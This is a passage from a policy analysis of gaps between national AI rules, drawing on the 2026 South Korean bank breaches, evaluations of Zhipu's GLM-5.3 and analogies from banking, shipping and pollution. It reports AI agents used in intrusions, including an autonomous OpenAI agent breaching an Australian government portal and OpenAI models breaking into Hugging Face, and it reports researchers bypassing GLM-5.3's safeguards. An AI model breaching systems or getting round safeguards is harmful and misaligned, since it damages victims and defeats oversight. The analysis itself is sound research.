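The committees found that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash had not contracted with or paid any Chinese developer, so their purchases wouldn't reveal which models they use. The $5,000 minimum also excludes cheaper uses, although the committees estimate that a few thousand dollars is enough to remove a model's safeguards. Anysphere's use of a Chinese base model for Composer 2 became public only because an outside developer noticed it.

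Alibaba, a Chinese company, trained the models that Airbnb, an American company, altered and now hosts. Airbnb's changes probably triggered no AI law in the United States, because the state laws apply only to very large models. Airbnb still answers to its customers under ordinary consumer and privacy law. American officials can question Airbnb about its changes, but they have no comparable power over Alibaba's training.

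Under a disclosure rule, Anysphere's customers would have learned about the Chinese base model sooner. It is harder to say what harm the rule would have prevented, because the uses the companies disclosed were ordinary business tasks. According to Prokerala, the committees also accepted that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if companies host the models on American servers.

The six-month estimate is also weaker evidence of dependence than it appears, since DoorDash said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. But the estimate matters for recalls, because if someone found a serious flaw in that one model, DoorDash might have to choose between running it for months and shutting down part of its system.

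The report gives the views of two Republican chairmen who want American companies to use American models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations in the report, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Readers can't tell from three hand-picked companies how common using Chinese models is, and they can't check the classified evidence. The companies' own figures are more reliable than the chairmen's conclusions about Beijing's strategy, because the companies had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models to Congress.

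### The South Korean breaches

The chairmen cited South Korea as an example of harm. Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into the systems of several financial institutions there, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

Early reports understated the scale of the attacks on South Korean financial firms. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 6 October that the attacks had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Eight days later, the Financial Services Commission, a South Korean regulator, put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 records, including names, contact details and resident registration numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

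The evidence is uneven, as the table shows.

| Claim | Basis | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks affected 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 records | The regulator's count | Official, but the total could rise |
| The attacker took card numbers | A news report | The regulator had found no evidence of this |
| The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool | Traces that investigators found, and the attacker's own files | Well supported |
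| A DeepSeek model did most of the AI work | The attacker's files, as analysed by one security company | Plausible, from a single analysis |
| The attacker speaks Chinese | The choice of tool and prompts written in Chinese | Moderate confidence |
| The attacker is a 26-year-old from Guangdong | A CV that the attacker asked an AI tool to write | Unverified |
| One person or group carried out all the attacks | Overlapping targets and files | Under investigation |

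ARTEX is an open-source program that tests networks for weaknesses. It has no language model of its own and sends requests to models made by other companies. A Chinese security engineer published it on GitHub in 2026 with a notice against using it on real online systems, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Security teams can legitimately use such tools to find weaknesses before attackers do.

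The details about the models come from CrowdStrike, an American security company that found the attacker's files in folders open to anyone. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

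Reports that the attacker "used Claude" are ambiguous because Claude Code can run on another company's model. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that it is unclear which model powered the remaining sessions. The attacker may have used an Anthropic model for some of the work, or only Anthropic's software.

The attacker's identity is even less certain. The CV gave an age of 26, but the attacker had earlier entered a birth date that would make them 19. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. The police had identified 28 internet addresses linked to the attacks and thought most served to hide the attacker's location.

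The chain almost certainly crossed borders. Chinese and American companies trained the models, a Chinese engineer wrote the tool, and the victims were in South Korea. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, a company that passes requests on to a model for a fee. If so, DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account, while the reseller could have seen the attacker's requests.

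Whether any step was outside every regime depends largely on that reseller. China's Interim Measures would cover it if it served the public in mainland China, but a reseller that served only foreigners from a country without AI rules might have had no duties. The engineer who wrote ARTEX trained no model and probably had no duties under model rules either. Unauthorised access is a crime in South Korea, however, so the police can investigate the break-ins, though they may never reach a suspect in another country.

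It is unclear whether a rule would have stopped the attacks. If DeepSeek had refused this customer, the attacker could have relied more on Zhipu's model or on Grok. A duty on resellers to check their customers might have slowed the attacker down, but it wouldn't affect anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the attacks would have worked with another model, or with ARTEX's older competitors and no AI.

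Better security at the banks is a strong alternative. The Financial Services Commission found deficiencies at 130 (23.4%) of the 555 firms it had reviewed by 8 October. Common problems included missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, despite repeated warnings from regulators.

That doesn't prove that these weaknesses let the attacker in. If the 16 affected firms were typical of the 555, about four would have had deficiencies anyway. A much higher number would suggest that basic security determined which firms were affected, but Park doesn't report how many of the 16 had deficiencies.

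An existing South Korean rule may have hindered the banks. It requires financial firms to keep certain systems separate from outside networks, and regulators had been discussing since June whether to relax it so that firms could use external AI tools to find weaknesses. After the attacks, the commission's chairman admitted that its early response had been inadequate and said it was considering the change.

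The same tool soon appeared in another campaign. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets. This second campaign makes it less likely that the South Korean case was a one-off, but it involved more than one developer's model.

### What governments found in Zhipu's model

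GLM-5.3, which was part of the South Korean case, is among the most closely examined open-weight models. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI outside China, announced it in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find security weaknesses and at first gave access only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released the weights under the MIT licence after two weeks of safety evaluation.

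In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

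Other tests give different results on how close it is to the best closed models. Zhipu reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covers one skill, and a real attacker has to combine several. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular set it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading closed ones.

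Anthropic researchers bypassed the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time using simple methods (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same methods failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a reason to publicise the contrast. The researchers also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people who defend computer systems. In any case, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

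GLM-5.3 was available to the whole world as soon as Zhipu posted the file. The release fell under Chinese rules if Zhipu also served the Chinese public, and under EU rules if the model passed the EU's thresholds. But the US government had no say in it. Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models.

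CAISI could test the weights and warn people, but by then others could already have copies. A compulsory test before release might have produced the same warning a few weeks earlier. Preventing the release would also have required the power to keep the weights private or to make Zhipu train the model differently.

### How far open models trail

Several organisations have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. They run the same tests on both and look for the closed model whose score is closest to the open model's.

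CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated GLM-5.3's predecessor, as did AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI published its estimate for GLM-5.3 in October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Closest closed models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
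| US government, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| UK government, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Epoch AI's estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on an index of cybersecurity tests, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

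The two governments compared release dates, while Epoch AI compared the best open model available in October with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag by Epoch AI's measure grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, then drops. Zhipu had announced GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after the closed models with similar scores, so Epoch AI's figure doesn't mean that open models fell further behind after June.

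The choice of dates also explains an apparent conflict with the House report. The chairmen wrote that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They relied on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 had abilities comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview five points ahead of GLM-5.3, but the lag is months rather than years on any of these measures. The lag may also have narrowed since 2025, because AISI measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September of that year.

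The lag in ability between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 shows how long defenders had to prepare. It is weak evidence of how much time a gap in the rules saved attackers, because that depends on when they would otherwise have got an equally useful model. Most attackers couldn't use Mythos Preview in April because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, so GLM-5.3 may have been the first model with such abilities that they could use.

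Safeguards also complicate the comparison. When the US and UK governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, they compared it with American closed models whose safeguards were switched off, according to CAISI. This is a sensible way to measure maximum capabilities, but the public gets the closed models with safeguards on. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker model if the stronger one refuses to answer.

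### Rising attack figures

Reports from Britain and Japan suggest that AI-assisted attacks became more common in the same months. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the methods weren't new and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

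Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven.

An increase that large probably reflects a real change in attacks, but it can't show how much of it came from gaps between regimes. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but that isn't a count. Companies may also report more after banks in a neighbouring country make the news, and a weakness in one widely used product can lead to hundreds of reports.

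The main problem is working out how many AI-assisted attacks resulted from differences between national rules, and even a perfect count of attacks would not solve it. Closed models were improving over the same months, and more people were learning to use AI agents, so attacks could have risen even if every country had identical rules. The British figures also combine two failures. An open model may never have faced a compulsory test, while resold access can involve a closed model whose developer has to follow several countries' laws. A rule about releasing weights would affect only open models.

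### Harm from closely regulated companies

Some of the clearest incidents involve companies subject to more AI rules than almost any others. In September 2026 Australia disclosed that an autonomous OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health statistics in June. OpenAI models also broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The South Korean attacker used an American model alongside the Chinese ones.

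The Australian case crossed a border, but OpenAI was already subject to at least two regimes: California's SB 53 and, because it sells models in Europe, the EU's AI Act. A requirement to contain agents securely might have prevented the breach, and California could impose one on OpenAI without any other country's help. The harm is therefore better evidence of weak rules or weak enforcement than of a gap between countries.

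This counts against the idea that models cause harm mainly when no regime covers them. But most people use the big companies' models, so those models should appear in more incidents even if supervision works. Suppose supervised models account for 90% of use and 60% of incidents. Unsupervised models would then cause fewer incidents in total but six times as many for the same amount of use. Nobody knows the real percentages, partly because companies can run open-weight models without telling anyone.

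Investigators are also more likely to recognise a closed model. OpenAI keeps records of what its models do and could identify itself after the Hugging Face incident. An open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer sends no records to its developer. In South Korea, the models' names became public because the attacker left files exposed. If the attacker had been more careful, investigators might not have known which models took part.

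### What incident records would need to contain

To measure the risk that a gap between national rules adds, investigators would have to trace each incident and establish where the model originated, who modified it, who hosted it, where the harm occurred and what the model contributed. The model's contribution matters because an attacker may use AI for work that a standard tool would have done equally well. The table applies these questions to South Korea.

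| Fact to record | Why it matters | What is known about the South Korean breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: the developer and exact version | Shows which rules applied to training and release | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 |
| Modifier: who changed the model, and whether they removed safeguards | Shows whether the version in use was ever tested | Not known |
| Host: who ran the model, and in which country | Shows who could have cut off access | Probably a reseller for DeepSeek, location not known |
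| Place of harm | Shows which authorities can investigate | South Korea |
| Contribution: what the attacker couldn't have done without it | Separates added risk from harm that would have happened anyway | Not known |

Investigators would also need the date of the attack and the date on which a supervised model first offered the same help.

With such records, the harm added by a gap would be fairly simple to calculate. Suppose a database contains 200 attacks that each caused €200,000 of damage, and in 60 of them the model passed through a step that no regime covered. If the attackers could have done the same damage with a supervised model in 45 of those 60 cases, only 15 depended on the gap, and the added harm was €3 million. Counting all 60 would overstate it at €12 million.

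Deciding which 15 is the difficult part, because no record can show what an attacker would have done instead. Investigators could estimate this by giving the same tasks to supervised models in a closed test environment, with the safeguards on. If those models refuse or fail, the attacker probably gained something from the unsupervised one. The test would have to use the versions available at the time of the attack, but companies often withdraw old versions within a year or two.

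The facts about an incident are also spread across several organisations. A bank knows what it lost, a hosting provider may know who sent the requests, and perhaps only whoever modified the model knows what changed in it. If these organisations are in different countries, the authority investigating the harm may be unable to compel those abroad to answer. This divided accountability makes incidents hard to count as well as to prosecute.

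## What banking, shipping and pollution show about moving to laxer jurisdictions

The record of AI incidents is too limited to show how much harm comes from differences between national rules. Banks, shipowners and factories have operated under such differences for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The evidence bears on three claims, though few cases support all of them: that firms move activity to places with lighter rules, that divided supervision lets problems go unnoticed, and that people suffer harm they would otherwise have avoided.

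### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) opened its first London branch in 1972 and eventually had about a million depositors. *The Independent*'s comment on its collapse describes a bank controlled from Abu Dhabi, legally located in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and largely managed in London, with a structure "designed to confuse" (The Independent). *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report, explains why each authority thought the bank was mainly somebody else's problem:

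- Luxembourg had chartered the holding company and one of the main banks, but neither did any banking there, so its officials didn't supervise the group.
- The Cayman Islands didn't regulate the banks they licensed, which was why banks went there.
- The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and left it to Luxembourg and the Caymans.
- The US Federal Reserve saw only small branches with state charters, over which it had no jurisdiction.

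BCCI also split its accounts between two auditors, one for each of its legal homes. In the mid-1970s, a young Pakistani with little money of his own applied to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. John Heimann, then New York's bank regulator, found that BCCI had no central regulator and no consolidated accounts, concluded that nobody could determine BCCI's true condition, and stopped the purchase. BCCI later bought American banks secretly through front men. The Federal Reserve approved one such takeover in 1981 after the buyers falsely assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the deal.

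In spring 1990 BCCI's auditors, Price Waterhouse, told the Bank of England about huge loan losses and evidence of fraud. The Bank of England agreed to a rescue instead of closing BCCI. Abu Dhabi, whose government and royal family were the majority shareholders, would cover the losses, and the auditors would certify the accounts for another year. The Bank of England also let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators later couldn't get at the records. It withheld information from the Federal Reserve, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

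The Bank of England tentatively agreed to let BCCI reorganise as three separate banks in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. It changed its mind in June 1991, when the auditors reported that they couldn't tell how far the fraud went and a New York prosecutor was close to an indictment. Regulators closed BCCI on 5 July.

The BCCI case is strong evidence that divided accountability can hide a problem. It is weaker evidence about relocation, because BCCI chose legal homes where it did no banking and so had little business to move. It is harder to say how much harm the divided accountability added. A British government statement in Hansard (1992) puts the blame for "the largest fraud in banking history" squarely on the criminals. According to extracts in The Independent, Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, also criticised the Bank of England for relying too much on the auditors,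 since its duty to supervise "cannot be delegated". Divided accountability helps explain how the fraud stayed hidden until 1990, but not why the bank stayed open for 15 months after the auditors reported the fraud, while customers went on depositing money.

The division gave each regulator a reason to protect its own residents first. The Federal Reserve wanted BCCI out of the United States but took no position on closing it worldwide, partly because it needed Abu Dhabi's money to prop up an American bank that BCCI secretly owned. American law on failed banks reflects the same priorities. According to a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, creditors of a foreign bank's American branch have first claim on the bank's American assets, whereas Britain and Luxembourg treat the whole bank as one entity.

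### Supervising the whole group

The United States closed its part of the gap in 1991 by giving the Federal Reserve more power over foreign banks. In July 1992 the Basle Committee (now usually spelled Basel), an international group of bank supervisors, published *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992). The FDIC, an American bank regulator, joined the effort, and the record of its press release (FDIC, 1992) lists BCCI as the bank involved.

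The standards make one authority, usually in the bank's home country, responsible for supervising the whole group. That authority must collect figures on the group's worldwide business, check them by inspection or other means, and be able to block corporate structures that hinder supervision. A bank needs consent from both its home country and the host country before it opens abroad. Supervisors must also be able to gather information from the bank's foreign offices.

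The last standard gives the others some force. If the home authority can't meet them and isn't working to do so, the host country should keep the bank out unless it takes on full supervision of the local business itself. Under such a rule, British regulators would have had to check whether Luxembourg was really supervising BCCI, rather than simply rely on it to do so. If it wasn't, they would have had to refuse the bank or supervise its British business themselves.

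The Basle Committee's minimum standards were not a treaty. The US government report *International Banking* notes that coordination between supervisors remained "purely voluntary" and that no single regulator oversaw international banks. A law article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argues that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. In 1996 the committee was still working out practical details, such as the standard procedures for cross-border inspections set out in *The supervision of cross-border banking*.

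### Where banks send their money

BCCI was a fraud, so its case tells us little about how ordinary banks respond to regulation. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) studied lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Their data on each country's rules came from three worldwide surveys of regulators. For every pair of countries, they calculated how fast the first country's banks increased their claims on the second, and compared this with the strictness of the rules in both. They controlled for factors such as distance, language and income.

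Claims grew by an average of 2.89% a year. Other things being equal, the country with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do attracted growth 2.25 percentage points higher than the country with the most. If that difference lasted ten years, $100 billion of claims would grow to about $167 billion instead of $134 billion. These countries are the two extremes, so most differences between countries would have a smaller effect.

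Strict rules at home also pushed money abroad. A typical difference in supervisors' power (one standard deviation) raised outflows from the stricter country by 1.29 points a year and lowered inflows to it by 1.15 points.

Lax rules were not enough by themselves, and their effects were much stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. In Houston and colleagues' separate analysis of total inflows, a typical difference in creditors' rights was associated with a difference of about 6 points in growth, far more than any of these differences in regulation. Banks apparently prefer lightly supervised countries where courts will still make borrowers repay.

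The study by Houston and colleagues supports the claim that activity moves to laxer jurisdictions, at least in the case of money. Governments could also be changing their rules in response to capital flows, which would reverse cause and effect. The researchers tried to rule this out by predicting regulation from factors such as latitude and ethnic diversity, which they argue don't affect bank flows directly, and got similar results. They measured where money went but did not measure whether any of it was lost.

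### Taking risks abroad

Ongena, Popov and Udell, in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, come closer to measuring risk. They examined loans to 9,613 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking sector, to see whether the rules in a bank's home country affected which foreign firms it lent to.

Ongena and colleagues compared towns within one country. In the Czech Republic, for example, one town's main bank might belong to Austria's Erste Group and another's to Belgium's KBC. Firms in both towns are subject to Czech law, so differences in who gets a loan may reflect differences between Austrian and Belgian rules. The researchers treated firms without audited accounts as riskier, because a bank can't easily check their finances.

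In the 2011 draft, Ongena and colleagues report that an unaudited firm was 6.9% less likely to be refused a loan when local banks' home-country restrictions on banking activities were at the 75th percentile of strictness rather than the 25th. For audited firms, the chance of refusal was about the same either way. In the published version, they find a similar but weaker pattern for capital requirements, and stronger effects where home supervision was less efficient.

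Strict rules on market entry had the opposite effect. Banks from countries that made it harder for competitors to enter the market lent more carefully abroad. The content of a rule may therefore matter more than how strict it is overall.

The study by Ongena and colleagues supports the claim that some rules move risk abroad instead of removing it. This goes further than showing that lending relocated, but the study can't show that the move added harm, or how much. The data didn't identify which bank had refused which firm, so the researchers had to match them by location. An unaudited firm may also be financially sound, and a risky loan can be useful to a small company that no other bank would serve.

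Banks can also reach laxer countries by buying banks there. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border takeovers and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets did. Karolyi writes in a summary of the work that not every form of regulatory arbitrage may be a cause for concern. A takeover might, for instance, bring better management to a badly run bank, so a flow of business to laxer places does not by itself show harm.

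### Flags of convenience

A merchant ship must be registered in a country, called its flag state, which is responsible for the ship's safety and its crew's conditions. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships whose owners have no other connection to the country. When an owner uses one for lower taxes or lighter rules, critics call it a flag of convenience. This is a nearly pure case of regulatory arbitrage, because changing flags takes little more than paperwork and the ship can keep the same owner, routes and cargo.

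Countries with busy ports can check foreign ships themselves instead of relying on the flag state. Under port-state control, their inspectors board these ships, check them against international standards and detain those that are unsafe. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinates this work for 27 active members, mostly in Europe. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found faults in 60% of these inspections, detained the ship in 4.18% and banned 19 ships from the region's ports.

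The results vary widely by flag. The table shows Paris MoU figures for 2023 to 2025 and percentages calculated from them.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% |
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
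| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run the best-known open registries. Their ships account for about a third of all inspections, and all three are on the Paris MoU's White List of good performers, although Panama's detention rate is more than four times Norway's. The worst detention rates belong to much smaller fleets. The Cayman Islands, which showed little interest in supervising BCCI, have the best record on the White List. An open registry is therefore not necessarily a bad one, perhaps because a flag whose ships are often detained loses customers.

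Shipping is good evidence that firms will move their legal home when moving is cheap, but the detention figures are weaker evidence that these moves add harm. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the rates don't describe a typical ship. Bad owners may also seek out lenient flags, in which case some of their ships would be unsafe under any flag. Inspectors also detain ships for serious faults whether or not anyone was hurt.

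Port inspections may prevent some accidents. The article *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that the equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific considers its success "proved" by falling casualty rates and their strong correlation with detention rates. The correlation doesn't prove that inspections reduced casualties, since ships and navigation have also improved for other reasons. The body also has an interest in concluding that it has succeeded.

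Ships can also avoid inspection by staying out of port. The Paris MoU warns of ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. It also reports a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates, which are plain evasion.

### Pollution havens

The pollution haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules in rich countries drive dirty industries to countries with weaker rules. For years, economists found little evidence of this. Some studies even found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters.

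*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) argues that earlier results came from flawed methods. Many earlier studies compared different industries or countries at a single point in time, so they couldn't separate the effect of regulation from other differences between them. For example, an industry might face high pollution costs and still export a lot because it had easy access to raw materials.

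Economists' usual measure of regulation, the share of an industry's value added spent on controlling pollution, was also misleading because it changes when the dirtiest firms leave. In an invented example, the dirty half of a sector spends 10% on pollution control and the clean half spends 2%, for an average of 6%. A new law doubles both costs, and the dirty half moves abroad. The clean half now spends 4%, so the sector's average has fallen while imports have risen. A researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that stricter regulation reduces imports.

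Levinson and Taylor instead followed about 130 American industries from 1977 to 1986, comparing each with itself over time. A 1% rise in an industry's pollution costs was associated with a 0.2% rise in net imports from Mexico and a 0.4% rise from Canada. They then tried to correct for the misleading measure by predicting pollution costs from the locations of dirty industries around the United States. The estimates rose to 0.4% for Mexico and 0.6% for Canada.

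Regulation still had a minor influence on trade, equal to about 10% of the growth in trade over the period for the average industry. The larger effect for Canada also fits poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which dirty industry moves to the poorest country available. Studies of this kind support relocation, but they can't establish added harm because, as *Pollution Havens* (2022) points out, they don't show where foreign production or pollution increased.

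Ederington and Levinson offer another reason why the effect was hard to find. In most industries, pollution control is a small part of total costs, and the industries where it costs most are the hardest to move. When they looked separately at polluting industries that could move easily, which they call "footloose", they found a significant effect on imports.

### Harm that researchers could measure

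*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) traces the effects of a US pollution rule on people's health in Mexico. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's stayed at 1.5. The new limit mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries.

Lead levels fell by 44% around the American plants where the new limit was binding. Exports of used batteries to Mexico, which had been flat, quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while comparable industries shrank slightly.

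Tanaka and colleagues measured the effect on health by comparing babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. Near the plants, the share with low birthweight started at 9.5% and rose by 2 percentage points relative to the areas farther out, or about 20 more underweight babies per 1,000 births. Among mothers using the health ministry's hospitals, who tend to be poorer, the rise was 4.8 points. The study found no significant effect among mothers using other hospitals.

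This is the best evidence in this section of added harm, because it covers the rule, the movement of the work and the injury. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new limit at a combined $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants, or less than $700,000 each. Evidently, even a modest saving can be enough to send work abroad when the goods are easy to ship and foreign plants are ready to take them.

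Mexico didn't systematically measure lead in the air outside its capital, so the study infers exposure from data on births. The Mexican figure also excludes the American rule's effect in the United States, where it presumably protected babies near plants. Battery recycling is an unusually dirty industry, so the result doesn't show that most environmental rules have the same effect.

### How well the comparison fits AI

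A leading AI developer, with its staff and data centres, is expensive to move, unlike money, ship registrations and used batteries. Ederington and Levinson's study found a similar problem for heavy polluters, which faced the highest costs of regulation but were the least able to leave. This is consistent with the lack of documented cases of a leading developer moving abroad to escape safety rules.

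Some AI work, such as training on rented chips and fine-tuning open-weight models, can easily move to another country. The evidence from banking and shipping probably applies better to these activities than to whole companies.

The banking results also suggest that an AI haven would probably be a rich, stable country with light AI rules rather than a lawless one. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants reliable power, courts that protect its property and a government that won't seize its equipment. Other governments can usually bargain with such countries, which weakens Nussbaum's picture of a corrosive offshore archipelago.

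Gaps between national rules are much more worrying for AI because models can be copied. When a recycler sends its batteries to Mexico, the harm grows with the number that move, whereas a single published model can reach every country. Suppose 20 developers could each build a dangerous open-weight model, and lax rules somewhere give each of them a 2% chance of releasing one untested this year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 33%, even though the 2% average would look negligible in a study of developers' behaviour. The added risk still depends on how soon a supervised developer would have released something equally dangerous.

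Pollution and AI also differ in where the harm falls. Lead from a recycling plant poisons its neighbours, who can complain to their own government. Mexico introduced a stricter rule for such plants in 2015. If most victims of a published AI model live abroad, the country that allowed its release has less reason to change its rules.

A ship that trades with Europe normally has to enter a European harbour, where an inspector can hold it until the owner repairs it. A downloaded open-weight model passes through no comparable checkpoint. The comparison works better for a closed model whose developer wants European customers, because the authorities can make market access depend on compliance.

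BCCI is the closest match for divided accountability, but it was one group with common owners, so supervisors could in principle put a single authority in charge of all of it. Companies in an AI chain often have separate owners, as Moonshot and Anysphere do, so supervising one company's whole group would still miss much of the chain.

Finally, AI's reach makes its harm harder to measure. Tanaka and colleagues could compare families near a plant with families a little farther away. But people everywhere can download a model the day it appears online, so no unaffected town remains for comparison. Economists took decades to find pollution havens even with detailed trade statistics, and no comparable data exist for AI. So the lack of a measured effect so far is only weak evidence that the effect is small.

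## Ways to close the gaps and what each costs

Inspectors can't stop a downloaded model at the border, so every proposal for closing the gaps relies on someone a government can reach, such as a developer that wants customers, a cloud company that rents out chips, or another government. In the original example, a company in A trains a model, a firm in B removes its refusals, and customers in C subscribe to the result. A remedy that works on the company in A may do nothing about the firm in B, which made the dangerous change.

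### Laws that reach abroad

A jurisdiction can apply its law to anyone who serves its residents, as the EU does. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing to answer its questions.

Such a law covers the company in A if it supplies C, and the firm in B because it sells in C. It doesn't cover models that developers keep in-house, and it has little effect on a seller with no staff or money in C. The EU's version also imposes few obligations on the firm in B, because the firm modified the model too little to count as a model provider. EU legislators could change that without any other country's agreement.

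Enforcing the law requires staff. The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan reported. By late September the AI Office had about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two kinds. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright, because they hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries. If a company ignores a request, the Commission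 can send another and then impose a fine.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

It isn't publicly known whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu received a request, or whether any of them has appointed a representative in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't name the recipients. Chinese developers could well be among the 30 or more companies that got copyright questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now, although many open-source developers don't need one.

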